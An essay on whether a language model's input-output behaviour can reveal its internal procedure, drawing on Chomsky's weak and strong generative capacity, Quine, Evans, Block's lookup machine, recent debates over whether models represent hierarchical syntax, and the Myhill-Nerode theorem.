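# Whether a language model's input-output behaviour can reveal its internal structure

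## The strings a system produces and the procedure that produces them

A language model is a neural network trained to assign probabilities to the next word or word-piece (a token) in a text. Researchers often test these models on grammar, for instance by checking whether a model gives "the keys to the cabinet are here" a higher probability than "the keys to the cabinet is here". A model may score very well on such tests, but the score doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The network may represent the sentence as phrases nested inside phrases, as most linguists believe human speakers do, or it may rely only on regularities of word order. It is difficult to tell which from the network's inputs and outputs alone.

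This difficulty predates neural networks. From the 1950s onward, the American linguist Noam Chomsky worked on the difference between the strings of words a language contains and the procedure that generates them. In logicians' terms, an extensional description of a system lists its output for each input without specifying how the system produces it, while an intensional description (with an "s") specifies the procedure. For example, one can square a whole number by multiplying it by itself or by adding up that many odd numbers starting from 1, so that 4 gives 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The two methods always give the same answer but share almost no steps. The logician Alonzo Church noted in 1941 that "function" can mean either the set of input-output pairs or the procedure. The two methods are the same function in the first sense but different functions in the second.

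### What goes in and what comes out

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. To produce text, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back into the model, repeating these steps until it draws a special end marker.

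The same steps give a probability to a whole string. Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2023), in *On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models*, write it as a product:

p(string) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × … × p(end, given the whole string)

If a model gives "dogs" a probability of 0.01 as the first word, "sleep" 0.02 after "dogs", and the end marker 0.1 after "dogs sleep", then the string "dogs sleep" has probability 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00002. Nowak and colleagues studied recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's chatbots, but the same formula applies to both.

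They also remark that treating a language model as a set of permitted strings is something of a category error. A model assigns probability to every string rather than sorting strings into grammatical and ungrammatical, and a short ungrammatical string can easily get a higher probability than a long grammatical one. A judgement of grammaticality therefore has to be derived from these probabilities by some comparison.

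### Phrases inside phrases

Consider the sentence "The man who is here is tall." On the page it is a row of seven words. Linguists analyse it as a nest:

[ [ the man [ who is here ] ] [ is tall ] ]

Each bracketed group is a constituent, a group of words that functions as a unit. "He" or "my uncle" can replace "the man who is here", and the sentence is still grammatical. No such replacement works for "here is tall", although those three words are also adjacent. *The Chomsky Hierarchy* (Hunter, 2020) treats interchangeability as central to this idea. On this account, putting two expressions in one category means ignoring every difference between them except how they combine with other expressions. A grammar must ignore some differences to be more than a finite list of sentences, but if it ignored all of them, it would allow any expression to go anywhere.

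A system has a hierarchical representation of the sentence if it encodes these nested constituents internally and uses that encoding to compute its output. The encoding must be used because a network might carry information about phrases that never affects its prediction of the next word.

### Chomsky's two ways of describing a language

In *On certain formal properties of grammars* (1959), Chomsky defined a language extensionally, as a collection of finite sentences over a fixed vocabulary, and a grammar as a function that enumerates exactly that collection. But in passages from the same period that Hunter quotes, he also asked that a grammar give each sentence a structural description, from which one could tell whether the sentence is ambiguous and which other sentences it resembles. These descriptions were trees, with constituents as their branches.

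One of Chomsky's test cases shows why generating the right strings was not enough for him. Suppose a grammar generates "John will come" and should also generate the question "will John come". Chomsky considered a type of grammar whose rules replace one symbol at a time, depending on the symbols next to it. Such a grammar can swap the subject and the auxiliary verb by replacing the noun-phrase symbol with a placeholder, then the auxiliary symbol with a noun-phrase symbol, and then the placeholder with an auxiliary symbol. This produces "will John come", but the tree that records these steps classifies "will" as a noun phrase and "John" as an auxiliary verb. According to Hunter, Chomsky counted this as a defect in the grammar, even though the string is correct English.

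By 1963 Chomsky had distinguished a grammar's weak generative capacity, the set of strings it generates, from its strong generative capacity, the set of structural descriptions it generates. *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) kept both terms. Two grammars are weakly equivalent if they produce the same strings, and strongly equivalent if they also assign those strings corresponding structures. A list of strings does not show which of them are ambiguous. *Minimal Computation and the Architecture of Language* (Chomsky, 2016) gives the example "Birds that fly instinctively swim", which can mean that the flying is instinctive or that the swimming is. When the adverb comes first, as in "Instinctively, birds that fly swim", only the swimming reading remains, because the adverb goes with the verb closest in the syntactic tree, even though "fly" is nearer in the string.

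Chomsky gave the contrast its best-known form in 1986, in the book *Knowledge of Language* and in a lecture, *Language and Problems of Knowledge*, that he gave in Madrid that April. E-language is language as a set of objects, whether utterances, sentences or sentences paired with meanings; the "E" suggests extensional and externalized. I-language is the system in the speaker's head. The 2016 paper expands the "I" as internal, individual and intensional. The intensional sense matters most for a neural network, since a network's weights are plainly internal to it and each trained network is an individual without further argument. Philosophers writing about human speakers have had other priorities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Idiolects* treats the intensional sense as less central.

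Chomsky ranked the procedure above the set for several reasons, and they do not all carry over to machines.

He thought, first, that the set had no definite boundary. "The child seems sleeping" is not well-formed English, yet English speakers immediately understand it in a way that Japanese speakers would not. Excluding it from the set would omit a fact about English. But if it is included because English speakers interpret it distinctively, sentences of Hindi may have to be included too, since English and Japanese speakers presumably also hear those differently from each other. This argument has little force for a language model, which assigns a definite number to every string, including Hindi ones, so its extension is precisely defined.

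Chomsky's next reason begins with the fact that many grammars can enumerate any given set of strings. If the set is all there is to get right, then choosing among them is a matter of convenience, as the philosopher W. V. Quine maintained. In *Knowledge of Language*, as quoted in Botha's *The Metaphysics Market* (1991), Chomsky accepts this consequence for the set: "there is no issue of correctness with regard to E-languages". But he denies that it holds for speakers. He argues that something about the brain makes one person a speaker of English and another a speaker of Japanese, and that there is a truth about what it is. Sets of sentences are not in anybody's brain, so studying only the sets does not address it. The argument applies almost unchanged to language models, and there is less room to doubt that such a truth exists, because a network's weights are stored in a file and nobody disputes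 that it performs one computation and not another. The open question is whether its outputs are enough to find out which.

He also argued that the set of sentences is a consequence of the procedure that produces it. A child receives a finite amount of data and develops a system from it, and that system determines the status of infinitely many strings the child has never encountered. Similarly, training a model on finite text produces weights, which determine a probability for every string, including those no one has written.

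These arguments rested on a view of explanation that Chomsky illustrated with a comparison, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Noam Chomsky*. Engineers who could inspect only the inputs and outputs of a sealed machine would try to infer what goes on inside it, and would not count a catalogue of output patterns as understanding it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Idiolects* (2004) brings out, what people say results from the language faculty together with memory, attention and social setting. Their behaviour is therefore evidence about the faculty but should not be equated with it.

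This leaves open how finely to distinguish procedures. Chomsky said that claims about an I-language are claims about the brain at some level of abstraction from its mechanisms. Botha found this unclear. He objected that the mind is already an abstraction from the brain, that the language is a further abstraction from a state of the mind, and that Chomsky said little about what the second abstraction adds. The worry is fair, and it also applies to networks. Renumbering a network's neurons, along with their connections, changes the listing of its weights but nothing of interest about the network. A useful intensional description has to be coarser than the list of weights and finer than the table of outputs. For example, "It groups words into nested constituents and picks the verb form by them" has about the right level of detail.

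### Two grammars with the same strings

The smallest example of the problem uses two grammars whose only word is "a". Each has a recursive rule and a rule that ends the recursion. The bar means "or".

Grammar 1: S → a S | a

Grammar 2: S → S a | a

To generate a string, start from S and apply rules until no S is left. Both grammars generate "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on without end, and nothing else. They are weakly equivalent. These are their trees for "aaa":

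```
Grammar 1          Grammar 2

  S                      S
 / \                    / \
a   S                  S   a
   / \                / \
  a   S              S   a
      |              |
      a              a
```

In Grammar 1 the last two words form a constituent, and in Grammar 2 the first two do. The grammars also belong to different classes in the hierarchy that Hunter describes. Every rule of Grammar 1 produces a word followed by at most one other symbol, which makes it a finite-state grammar, the most restricted type. Grammar 2 has its repeating symbol on the left, so it meets only the looser, context-free condition.

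Now add probabilities, to bring the example closer to a language model. Let each grammar choose its repeating rule with probability 0.5 and its stopping rule with probability 0.5. Generating "aaa" takes two repetitions and one stop, in either grammar:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

A string of n words has probability 0.5ⁿ in either grammar. Calculating the probability word by word, as a language model does, gives the same result. The first word is certain to be "a", and after each word there is a 0.5 chance of another "a" and a 0.5 chance that the string ends, so "aaa" has probability 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5. A person who knew the exact probability of every string would still have no grounds for preferring one tree to the other.

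"Strong equivalence" also has a second meaning. Nowak and colleagues call two probabilistic machines strongly equivalent if their complete runs can be paired one-to-one so that both runs in each pair produce the same string with the same probability. If we apply that definition to derivations, the two toy grammars are strongly equivalent, since each has exactly one derivation per string and the probabilities match. They are not strongly equivalent in Chomsky's sense, because their trees differ. Chomsky's sense is the relevant one here because the question about nested phrases depends on the tree.

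Two grammars can generate exactly the same arithmetic expressions but assign them different trees, and the tree can change an expression's value. For 1 + 2 × 3, one grammar might always group 2 × 3 together, while the other also allows 1 + 2 as a group. Evaluating the expression by its tree then gives 7 under the first grammar and either 7 or 9 under the second.

Structure can also affect which strings a grammar generates once constituents take part in more than one rule. If both toy grammars are allowed to replace any S with the word "b", Grammar 1 generates "aab" and Grammar 2 generates "baa", and neither generates the other's string. The strings now reveal a structural difference that was previously hidden. But the enlarged Grammar 1 generates any number of a's, with or without a "b" at the end, and it is easy to write another grammar that generates the same strings while grouping the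 a's from the left. Observing "aab" therefore counts against Grammar 2 but not against every left-grouping grammar. There are mathematical theorems about when strings determine a grammar.

### Two rules for making a question

English yes-no questions provide a more natural example, which researchers have used constantly. Either of two rules could turn "The man is tall" into "Is the man tall?" A linear rule, which refers only to word order, moves the first "is" to the front. A hierarchical rule, which refers to constituents, moves the "is" that belongs to the main clause and ignores any inside a clause that modifies a noun. The table applies both rules to three statements, with an asterisk marking an ungrammatical result. "The man who is here is tall" comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article, and the longest statement is modelled on another example there.

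| Statement | Move the first "is" | Move the main clause's "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The man is tall. | Is the man tall? | Is the man tall? |
| The man who is here is tall. | *Is the man who here is tall? | Is the man who is here tall? |
| The nurse who is deciding which patient is next is busy. | *Is the nurse who deciding which patient is next is busy? | Is the nurse who is deciding which patient is next busy? |

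The rules give the same result for the first statement but different results for the second. A learner who had heard only sentences like the first could have adopted either rule, and listeners would not be able to tell which.

Getting the second statement right does not by itself show that a system used the hierarchical rule, because there are many linear rules and some of them give the same answer. "Move the second 'is'" works on the second statement but fails on the third, where it takes the "is" out of "which patient is next". "Move the last 'is'" gets all three statements right without any reference to clauses. Distinguishing it from the hierarchical rule takes a different sort of sentence, such as "The man is sure that she is here", which it turns into "*Is the man is sure that she here?" Each well-chosen sentence eliminates a particular rule or family of rules.

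### How much output, and over which inputs

The claim that two systems "behave the same" is incomplete until one says what was compared and how widely.

The output may be generated text, string probabilities or full logits, and text is the least informative of these. A continuation with a one-in-a-million chance will probably not appear in a thousand samples, so its absence is weak evidence that the model cannot produce it. Text also depends on the program that selects the tokens. If that program always picks the most probable token, two models can write identical text on every prompt even though one gives its top token a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.6.

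String probabilities would separate those two models. They also let the investigator choose the strings. One can directly compare the probabilities of "Is the man who is here tall?" and its ungrammatical counterpart, even if the model would practically never write either.

Full logits are the scores for the entire vocabulary at each position. They contain slightly more information than the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. They are also the output closest to the network's internal computations. In the notation of Nowak and colleagues, the scores are a matrix multiplied by the network's hidden state, the list of numbers in which it encodes the text so far. Logits therefore probably reveal something about that state, but two networks can produce the same logits through different earlier computations.

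The other half of the claim is the range of inputs over which the systems agree. The narrowest range is a finite list of test sentences. For example, "move the last 'is'" agrees with the hierarchical rule on all three statements in the table. A wider range is the whole training distribution, meaning everything the source of the training text would be likely to supply. If that source never supplied a question whose subject contained its own "is", then "move the first 'is'" and the hierarchical rule could match across the entire distribution and still disagree on "The man who is here is tall". That sentence would be an out-of-distribution input, meaning one of a kind the training text did not contain.

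The widest range is every possible input. No experiment can test them all, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. Covering every input requires reasoning about how the systems work, as with the toy grammars, where one line of arithmetic accounts for every string.

The two examples therefore pose different problems for an investigator. Any two of the question rules have different extensions, so an investigator who thinks to try the right sentence can tell them apart. Grammar 1 and Grammar 2 have the same extension and give every string the same probability, so no sentence can distinguish them.

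## Philosophical arguments about inferring a procedure from behaviour

Long before language models existed, philosophers asked whether behaviour can reveal the procedure that produces it. They explored the question through imaginary cases, including two groups of Danish schoolboys, a language of a hundred sentences and a machine with an impossibly large memory. Their arguments also apply to neural networks, though most need some adjustment.

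### Quine's schoolboys

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two grammars of English that generate exactly the same sentences, one drawing on the Latin grammarians and the other a streamlined system by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, meaning that they describe it truly. But each grammar guides only the boys who learned from it, because Quine counted a rule as guiding people only if they know it and can state it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native speakers without guiding them.

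Chomsky wanted something between fitting and guiding, namely rules that guide speakers who cannot state them. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains, people can rarely say what they know in this sense, and most of it is inaccessible to consciousness. Quine's case against it runs roughly as follows:

1. The claim that one grammar tacitly guides a speaker, and an equivalent one does not, makes sense only if it connects with something the speaker is disposed to do in observable circumstances.
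2. Accepting and rejecting sentences cannot be that something, because the two grammars accept and reject the same ones.
3. Nobody has specified what else it might be.
4. So the claim has, as yet, no clear content.

Quine was demanding criteria more than issuing a denial. He allowed that speakers might be disposed to make certain transformations or inferences and not others, and that such dispositions could count as evidence. But he would not accept simply asking native speakers whether the real constituents of "ABC" are "AB" and "C" or "A" and "BC", because the question relies on the notion that needs a test.

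A chatbot asked to bracket a sentence answers with more text, which may have little to do with how the network processes sentences. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) similarly argue in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that a model might use an entirely different system for explicit questions about grammar than for producing ordinary text.

Chomsky answered that linguists are in the same position as other scientists. Any finite body of evidence is compatible with more than one theory in physics too, but physicists don't conclude that there is no fact about which theory is true. Quine thought that the indeterminacy of meaning went deeper than this, but some readers have treated the two problems as one. Martin and Smith (1974) traced the indeterminacy of translation to the guesswork in any inference from observation to theory, and noted that for Quine it affects all other kinds of theory too.

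Chomsky also held that evidence about a speaker's grammar can come from beyond that speaker's own judgements and language. In *Knowledge of Language* he argued that facts about Japanese can bear on the grammar of English. Suppose two English grammars generate the same sentences, but children could learn one of them only if they were born with expectations that would make Japanese unlearnable. An infant can learn either language, depending on where it grows up, so that grammar is not the one in English speakers' heads, even though it generates the same sentences as the other.

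This is a good reply to anyone who thinks there is no fact for the grammarian to get right, but its evidence depends on the assumption that infants start out alike. There is plainly a fact about which procedure a language model uses, but two networks are not guaranteed to have started out alike, so what one learned from Japanese text may not be evidence of how another processes English.

Quine also pointed out that grammarians might need trees for their own convenience, whether or not speakers have them in mind. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Peter Geach: the words "Plato was bald" occur in "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald", but they aren't a genuine component of it. The rules for building new sentences are simpler if the grammar marks the genuine components. Quine's point still applies to models, because trees might give the shortest description of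 a model's outputs even if the network computes those outputs without them.

### A language of a hundred sentences

The British philosopher Gareth Evans found a way to meet Quine's demand for criteria. His paper "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981) describes a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence combines one name with one predicate, for instance to say that John is bald or that Harry is happy, so there are 100 sentences. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* (2020) sets out three theories of what a speaker of this language knows:

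| Theory | What the speaker knows | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | The meaning of each whole sentence | 100 |
| T2 | The meaning of each name and predicate, plus one rule for combining them | 21 |
| T3 | The meaning of each name and predicate, with the way to combine built into each predicate | 20 |

All three theories give every sentence the same meaning, so a T1 speaker and a T2 speaker would say the same things and understand each other perfectly. Evans proposed that the speakers differ in which parts of the language each one learns or loses at the same time.

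If someone introduces an eleventh name, "Mary", in the sentence "Mary is bald", the T2 speaker can now understand ten new sentences, one for each predicate, while the T1 speaker can understand only that one. The T2 speaker also loses the ability to understand all ten sentences about John at once if an illness destroys their grasp of "John".

Such evidence can be very strong. Suppose a speaker has lost exactly ten sentences, and all ten are about John. If T1 is true and the speaker loses sentences independently of one another, all of the roughly 17 trillion possible sets of ten are equally likely. Only 20 of them consist of all the sentences with a given name or a given predicate, so the chance of such a pattern is about one in 870 billion. Under T2, a single injury would be expected to produce such a pattern.

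The argument goes from patterns of learning and loss to the causal structure behind the speaker's abilities, and from there to the theory that matches it. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project*, similarly summed up Evans's view as requiring the form of a theory of meaning to respect the presumed causal structure of the physical states, probably neural ones, behind the speaker's dispositions. The philosopher Martin Davies developed this into what is known as the mirror constraint, which requires the steps by which a theory derives a sentence's meaning to mirror the causal structure of the speaker's ability to understand it.

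Davies also found a weakness in Evans's evidence. The calculation above assumes that a T1 speaker loses sentences independently, and Davies imagined a speaker for whom this is false. This speaker's brain stores the 100 sentence meanings as a plain list, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. The cells need two nutrients, one flowing along the rows and the other down the columns, so a blockage in one channel can kill the cells for every sentence about John. The pattern of loss looks compositional although the speaker knows only a list. Davies explained that the pattern misleads because the nutrients are not sensitive to the information in the cells.

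He therefore added evidence from revision. Suppose the speaker finds out that "John" names somebody else. A T2 speaker corrects one item, which changes the meanings of ten sentences, while the speaker with the grid has to correct ten cells separately. Revision also helps distinguish T2 from T3. A speaker who came to understand the combination of names and predicates differently would have one thing to change under T2 and ten under T3. Davies subtitled his 1987 paper on this "Can a 5 % Difference Matter?", presumably because 21 items are 5 per cent more than 20.

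*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* points out that someone could tell a nutrient story about revision too, in which a mechanism rewrites the whole row whenever one cell in it changes. Each new kind of evidence excludes some causal structures but does not exclude more contrived ones. It is unclear, though, what a speaker with such a contrived structure would lack, since a grid whose rows a speaker learns, loses and corrects as units is arguably a way of representing names, even if it began as a list.

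Much of the later debate was about whether any of this counts as knowledge. The belief that a substance is poisonous can be used to avoid it, to protect a family from it or to plan a murder, whereas the rule for combining names with predicates is used only in speaking and understanding. Wright added that the structure Evans and Davies had identified might reflect the speaker's sensitivity to syntax and have nothing to do with meaning. Alexander Miller's *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) defends the mirror constraint and argues that Wright's alternative presupposes it. Wright's objection does not affect the question of whether a network represents nested phrases, because that question is only about syntax.

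Evans and Davies offer evidence from outside the table of inputs and outputs at a single moment. People who can query a finished model but not change it don't have that evidence, because the weights stay fixed. As a partial substitute, they can introduce a new word in the prompt and see whether the model uses it correctly in other kinds of sentences. But the prompt is part of the input, so a second procedure with exactly the same outputs would also pass this test. Getting the full range of evidence requires retraining the network or damaging it.

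### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject without working anything out. Programmers first list every possible conversation of that length in which one party's contributions are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

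Block argued that a machine that retrieves stored replies could respond sensibly to anything and yet have "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that no capacity for sensible behaviour is sufficient for intelligence, and that internal processing matters. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports a consensus among philosophers that such a system would not be intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's diagnosis, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it is not intelligent. The example is useful here however that dispute is settled, because retrieving a stored reply and composing one are different procedures.

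Block considered the objection that nobody could build his machine. He started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences, then supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour-long conversation contains a hundred sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

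Actual networks, though, are too small to store a separate probability for every string. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of twenty tokens, while a network with a trillion 16-bit weights holds about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The network still assigns a probability to every one of those strings, so it must compute the probabilities from something much smaller than a full list.

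This argument is sound, and it rules out the idea that a language model is literally Block's machine, but it barely narrows down which computation the model performs. A table that stores only the probability of each token given the previous one has 50,000 × 50,000 entries, or 2.5 billion numbers, which would fit on a laptop. With a short list of probabilities for the first token, it can score all 10⁹⁴ strings by looking up twenty numbers and multiplying them. The table therefore computes in the sense that the size argument requires, but it doesn't represent phrases. Given "the keys to the cabinet", its probabilities for "is" and "are" depend only on the word "cabinet".

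Modern models predict text far better than such a table could, so their performance rules it out. The size argument rules out only the complete list.

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) uses performance in this way, relying on tests that a model should fail if it has only memorized a list of cases. In one test, Li and colleagues trained a network on transcripts of the board game Othello that listed only the moves. At best, its moves were legal 99.99% of the time. They then retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the tree of possible games. It still played legal moves 99.98% of the time on games from the full tree, although it had never seen many of the positions. In another test, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty pairs of colour names and numerical colour codes, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name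 was among its top three answers 34% of the time. This figure was 36% when the researchers reassigned all the codes in a way that kept the colours' relative positions, and 13% when they shuffled the codes randomly.

Defenders of the lookup picture can reply that models retrieve approximate matches. Yetman gives the example of a translator that has stored the French for "cat" and "kitten" and meets the new word "kitty". It compares pairs of letters, finds that "kitty" shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", and answers "chaton". Yetman responds that a system which sorts inputs by stored features is already using representations of those features. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that the system represents phrases. A network could sort sentences by stored fragments of word order, and so use representations in this sense, without having nested constituents.

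The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the size limit could be built into the definition of intelligence, making it the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that this concedes his point, because the added condition concerns internal processing. He also described devices that might avoid the explosion and still differ from the people they imitate. One contains a description of all your neurons and solves equations about your brain to calculate, step by step, what you would type.

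A model may also perform different computations on different inputs. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review evidence that one model can contain memorized passages, statistics about short word sequences, shallow heuristics and more general mechanisms. They recommend asking which of these the model relies on for a given task. On that view, a network might use the structure of the phrase in one sentence and a memorized fragment in the next.

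### What linguists assume about speakers

Linguists routinely infer grammars from behaviour. They ask speakers whether sentences are acceptable and draw conclusions about constituents that no one can see. One objection to rejecting such inferences for networks is that they would then seem to be illegitimate for people too, which would invalidate most of syntax. Since linguists have learned a good deal this way, the objection goes, rejecting the inference must be a mistake.

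I think the objection succeeds against a complete ban on the inference. It doesn't show that the inference is equally safe in both cases, because linguists always combine judgements with assumptions about the people who make them.

The most important assumption is that all speakers share one inborn capacity for language. This lets linguists pool evidence across people and languages, as in Chomsky's reply to Quine. One pattern they use, from Katzir's *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* (2023), is that no known language has a word like "gleeb", where "Gleeb boys smoke" would mean that there are more boys than smokers, although the verb "outnumber" expresses that relation. If two grammars fit English equally well and one of them would lead us to expect words like "gleeb", the other is the better hypothesis about English speakers. Researchers can't presume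 this kind of similarity between networks, which may differ in design, training text and random starting weights, so they have to test whether a finding about one network holds for another.

Linguists also assume that a speaker's knowledge of a language (competence) differs from how the speaker uses it on a given occasion (performance). Most people stumble over "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", but they often work it out given more time, so linguists attribute the difficulty to limited working memory rather than to a gap in grammatical knowledge. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours*, traces this distinction to a problem about language use. What people say is appropriate to their circumstances but not caused by them, so generative linguists gave up on explaining use and studied the system that makes it possible.

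Katzir argues that language models have no such division. When GPT-3.5 misread a sentence of this kind, extra time didn't help, so the fault lay in its knowledge of the language. That contrast with people has weakened since 2023, because newer models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which often improves their accuracy. But errors are still hard to interpret. If a model chooses the right verb form 95% of the time, it may have a hierarchical rule that sometimes misfires, or a linear rule that happens to be right in 95% of the test sentences. Linguists studying people can use independent evidence about memory and attention to help them decide, but for a model they would first have to collect the corresponding evidence.

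Researchers know things about language models that nobody knows about people, including the exact architecture and sometimes every word of the training text. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, argues that it may be premature to dismiss models by appeal to the distinction between competence and performance, because experimenters can closely control what a model learns from and intervene on it directly. These advantages could eventually support inferences as good as those linguists make about people, but the inferences would be different and would rest on their own assumptions.

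### The dispute over language models

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi infers a model's internal structure from its success at prediction. He argues that sentences have hidden structure, and that knowing this structure helps to predict the next word. Training adjusts a very flexible network until it predicts well, so the network learns the hidden structure. Piantadosi concludes that a trained model contains a genuine theory of language in an unfamiliar form.

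He illustrates this with a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with distance squared. The physicist writes one equation that covers both possibilities:

F = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

Fitting the parameter α is then the same as choosing between theories, because the first law is right if measurements give α close to 1, and the second is right if they give α close to 0.

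The illustration works because each value of α gives different predictions. Suppose the physicist had written F = (α + β)/r² instead. The measurements would determine only the sum of α and β, so α = 1 and β = 2 would fit as well as α = 2 and β = 1. If α and β stood for two different physical causes, perfect predictions would not reveal how much each contributed. A network may have this problem on a much larger scale. Its predictive success shows that training found something that predicts well, but not that only nested phrases would do. Besides predictive success, Piantadosi cites studies of internal states that found tree structures similar to those linguists draw, and he grants that working out what the parameters mean takes additional scientific work.

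In his reply to Piantadosi, Katzir argues that making the same distinctions as people after similar training is only a weak necessary condition for a model to be like them, and that models fail to meet even this condition. One of his tests concerns a constraint that the linguist John Ross described in 1967. English allows "the book that Mary read yesterday and that John will review tomorrow", where "the book" fills a gap in both clauses, but not "the book that Mary read yesterday and that John will review her article tomorrow", where only the first clause has a gap. In April 2023 ChatGPT preferred the ungrammatical version in such a pair, and Katzir and two colleagues had earlier found that four other models failed on the same constraint.

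Results from 2023 are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Katzir anticipated this, and wrote that a later model's success would not change his conclusion, because his point concerns what a system learns from a given amount of data. His argument, like Evans's, is therefore from acquisition rather than from finished outputs. Some of his evidence comes from asking ChatGPT to judge sentences, and those judgments may not reflect the system that produces its ordinary text. Such judgments can also be hard for anyone to make. Futrell and Mahowald describe a test in which other critics asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical, given a made-up meaning for "glart", and admit that they weren't sure of the answer themselves.

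Futrell and Mahowald were replying to some 25 commentaries on their article about linguistics and language models in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They think many of the sceptics share one bad argument, which they call the String Statistics Strawman:

1. Language is a generative system that builds sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models, like the older Markov models, which predict each word from the few before it, learn statistics from surface strings.
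3. Chomsky established in 1957 that such statistics cannot characterize a system of the kind described in step 1.
4. So language models do not model language in that sense.

They argue that the conclusion does not follow. A system that learns from strings can represent more than strings, just as children who learn from sounds can represent more than sounds. A system that produces probabilities can also have hierarchical structure, as the two toy grammars for strings of a's did with their trees.

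Futrell and Mahowald are clearly right about this, but their reply shows only that a language model could represent nested phrases. They acknowledge that whether a given model does so is an empirical matter. They think current models do represent hierarchical structure, and they give more weight to measurements and interventions inside the networks than to behavioural tests.

Two of the commentaries, one by Resnik and one by Nair and Phillips, contain an objection that doesn't depend on the strawman. It relies on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of explanation: what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Resnik, Nair and Phillips argue that a model may match people at the first level without this justifying any conclusion about the other two. Resnik imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading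 everything humans have ever written, and asks why anyone would expect the mechanisms in their heads to correspond to ours.

Futrell and Mahowald expect more convergence than Resnik does because of the contravariance principle, which is the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. Resnik doubts that the principle applies to language, which he thinks breaks down into very distinct subproblems, whereas Futrell and Mahowald think people process sound, syntax and meaning in a more unified way. They concede that convergence might not happen even if it is possible. The principle also doesn't establish how hard a task must be before only one algorithm can do it, or whether predicting text is that hard.

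Resnik also points out that sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal if they had sharks with easily examined brains in their laboratory. They no doubt would, but by examining the sharks. Counting the fish each species caught would not have revealed the electric sense, though an experiment that blocked the electric signal might have.

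## Mathematical results on what outputs determine

For some systems, mathematicians have proved exactly how much a complete record of behaviour reveals about the procedure behind it, and the answer varies greatly between kinds of system. Each theorem assumes that the system belongs to a certain class, an assumption that the outputs alone cannot justify.

### The smallest finite-state machine

A deterministic finite-state machine is about the simplest device that can classify strings. It has a fixed number of internal states and reads a string one symbol at a time. Its next state depends only on its current state and the symbol it reads. When the string ends, the machine accepts or rejects it based on its current state.

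Suppose such a machine accepts exactly the binary numerals that are divisible by three, such as 11 (three) and 110 (six). Someone who can see only which strings it accepts can still learn a lot about its states. For example, adding a final 1 to the beginnings 1 and 10 gives 11 (three) and 101 (five). The machine accepts 11 and rejects 101, so it must have been in different states after 1 and after 10. No continuation distinguishes 1 from 100 in this way, because one and four leave the same remainder when divided by three.

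John Myhill and Anil Nerode's 1957 theorem sorts the beginnings of strings into classes. Two beginnings are in the same class if adding the same continuation to both always produces strings that are either both in the language or both outside it. A finite-state machine can recognize a language only if the number of classes is finite, and the smallest deterministic machine for the language has exactly one state per class. All deterministic machines of that size that recognize the language are identical except for the names of their states. Divisibility by three has three classes, one for each remainder, so only one three-state machine recognizes it.

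Complete knowledge of behaviour therefore yields the smallest procedure here, but the actual device may be larger. A machine could instead track the remainder on division by six and accept when it is 0 or 3. This machine would have six states and accept exactly the same numerals. Its states would also distinguish odd numbers from even ones, which would never affect its output.

The theorem does show that any deterministic device with this behaviour, including the larger one, must at least distinguish the three remainders somehow. The same reasoning applies to a language model. If two beginnings of a text lead to different probabilities for some continuation, the network's internal state must differ after them. This is a weak requirement for a transformer, which can draw on stored activations for every earlier token. Its full state will nearly always differ after different texts, whether or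 not it groups words into phrases.

The uniqueness also depends on determinism. A nondeterministic finite-state machine can have several possible next states for the same input, and it accepts a string if any path through its states ends in acceptance. One language can have several smallest nondeterministic machines that differ in structure.

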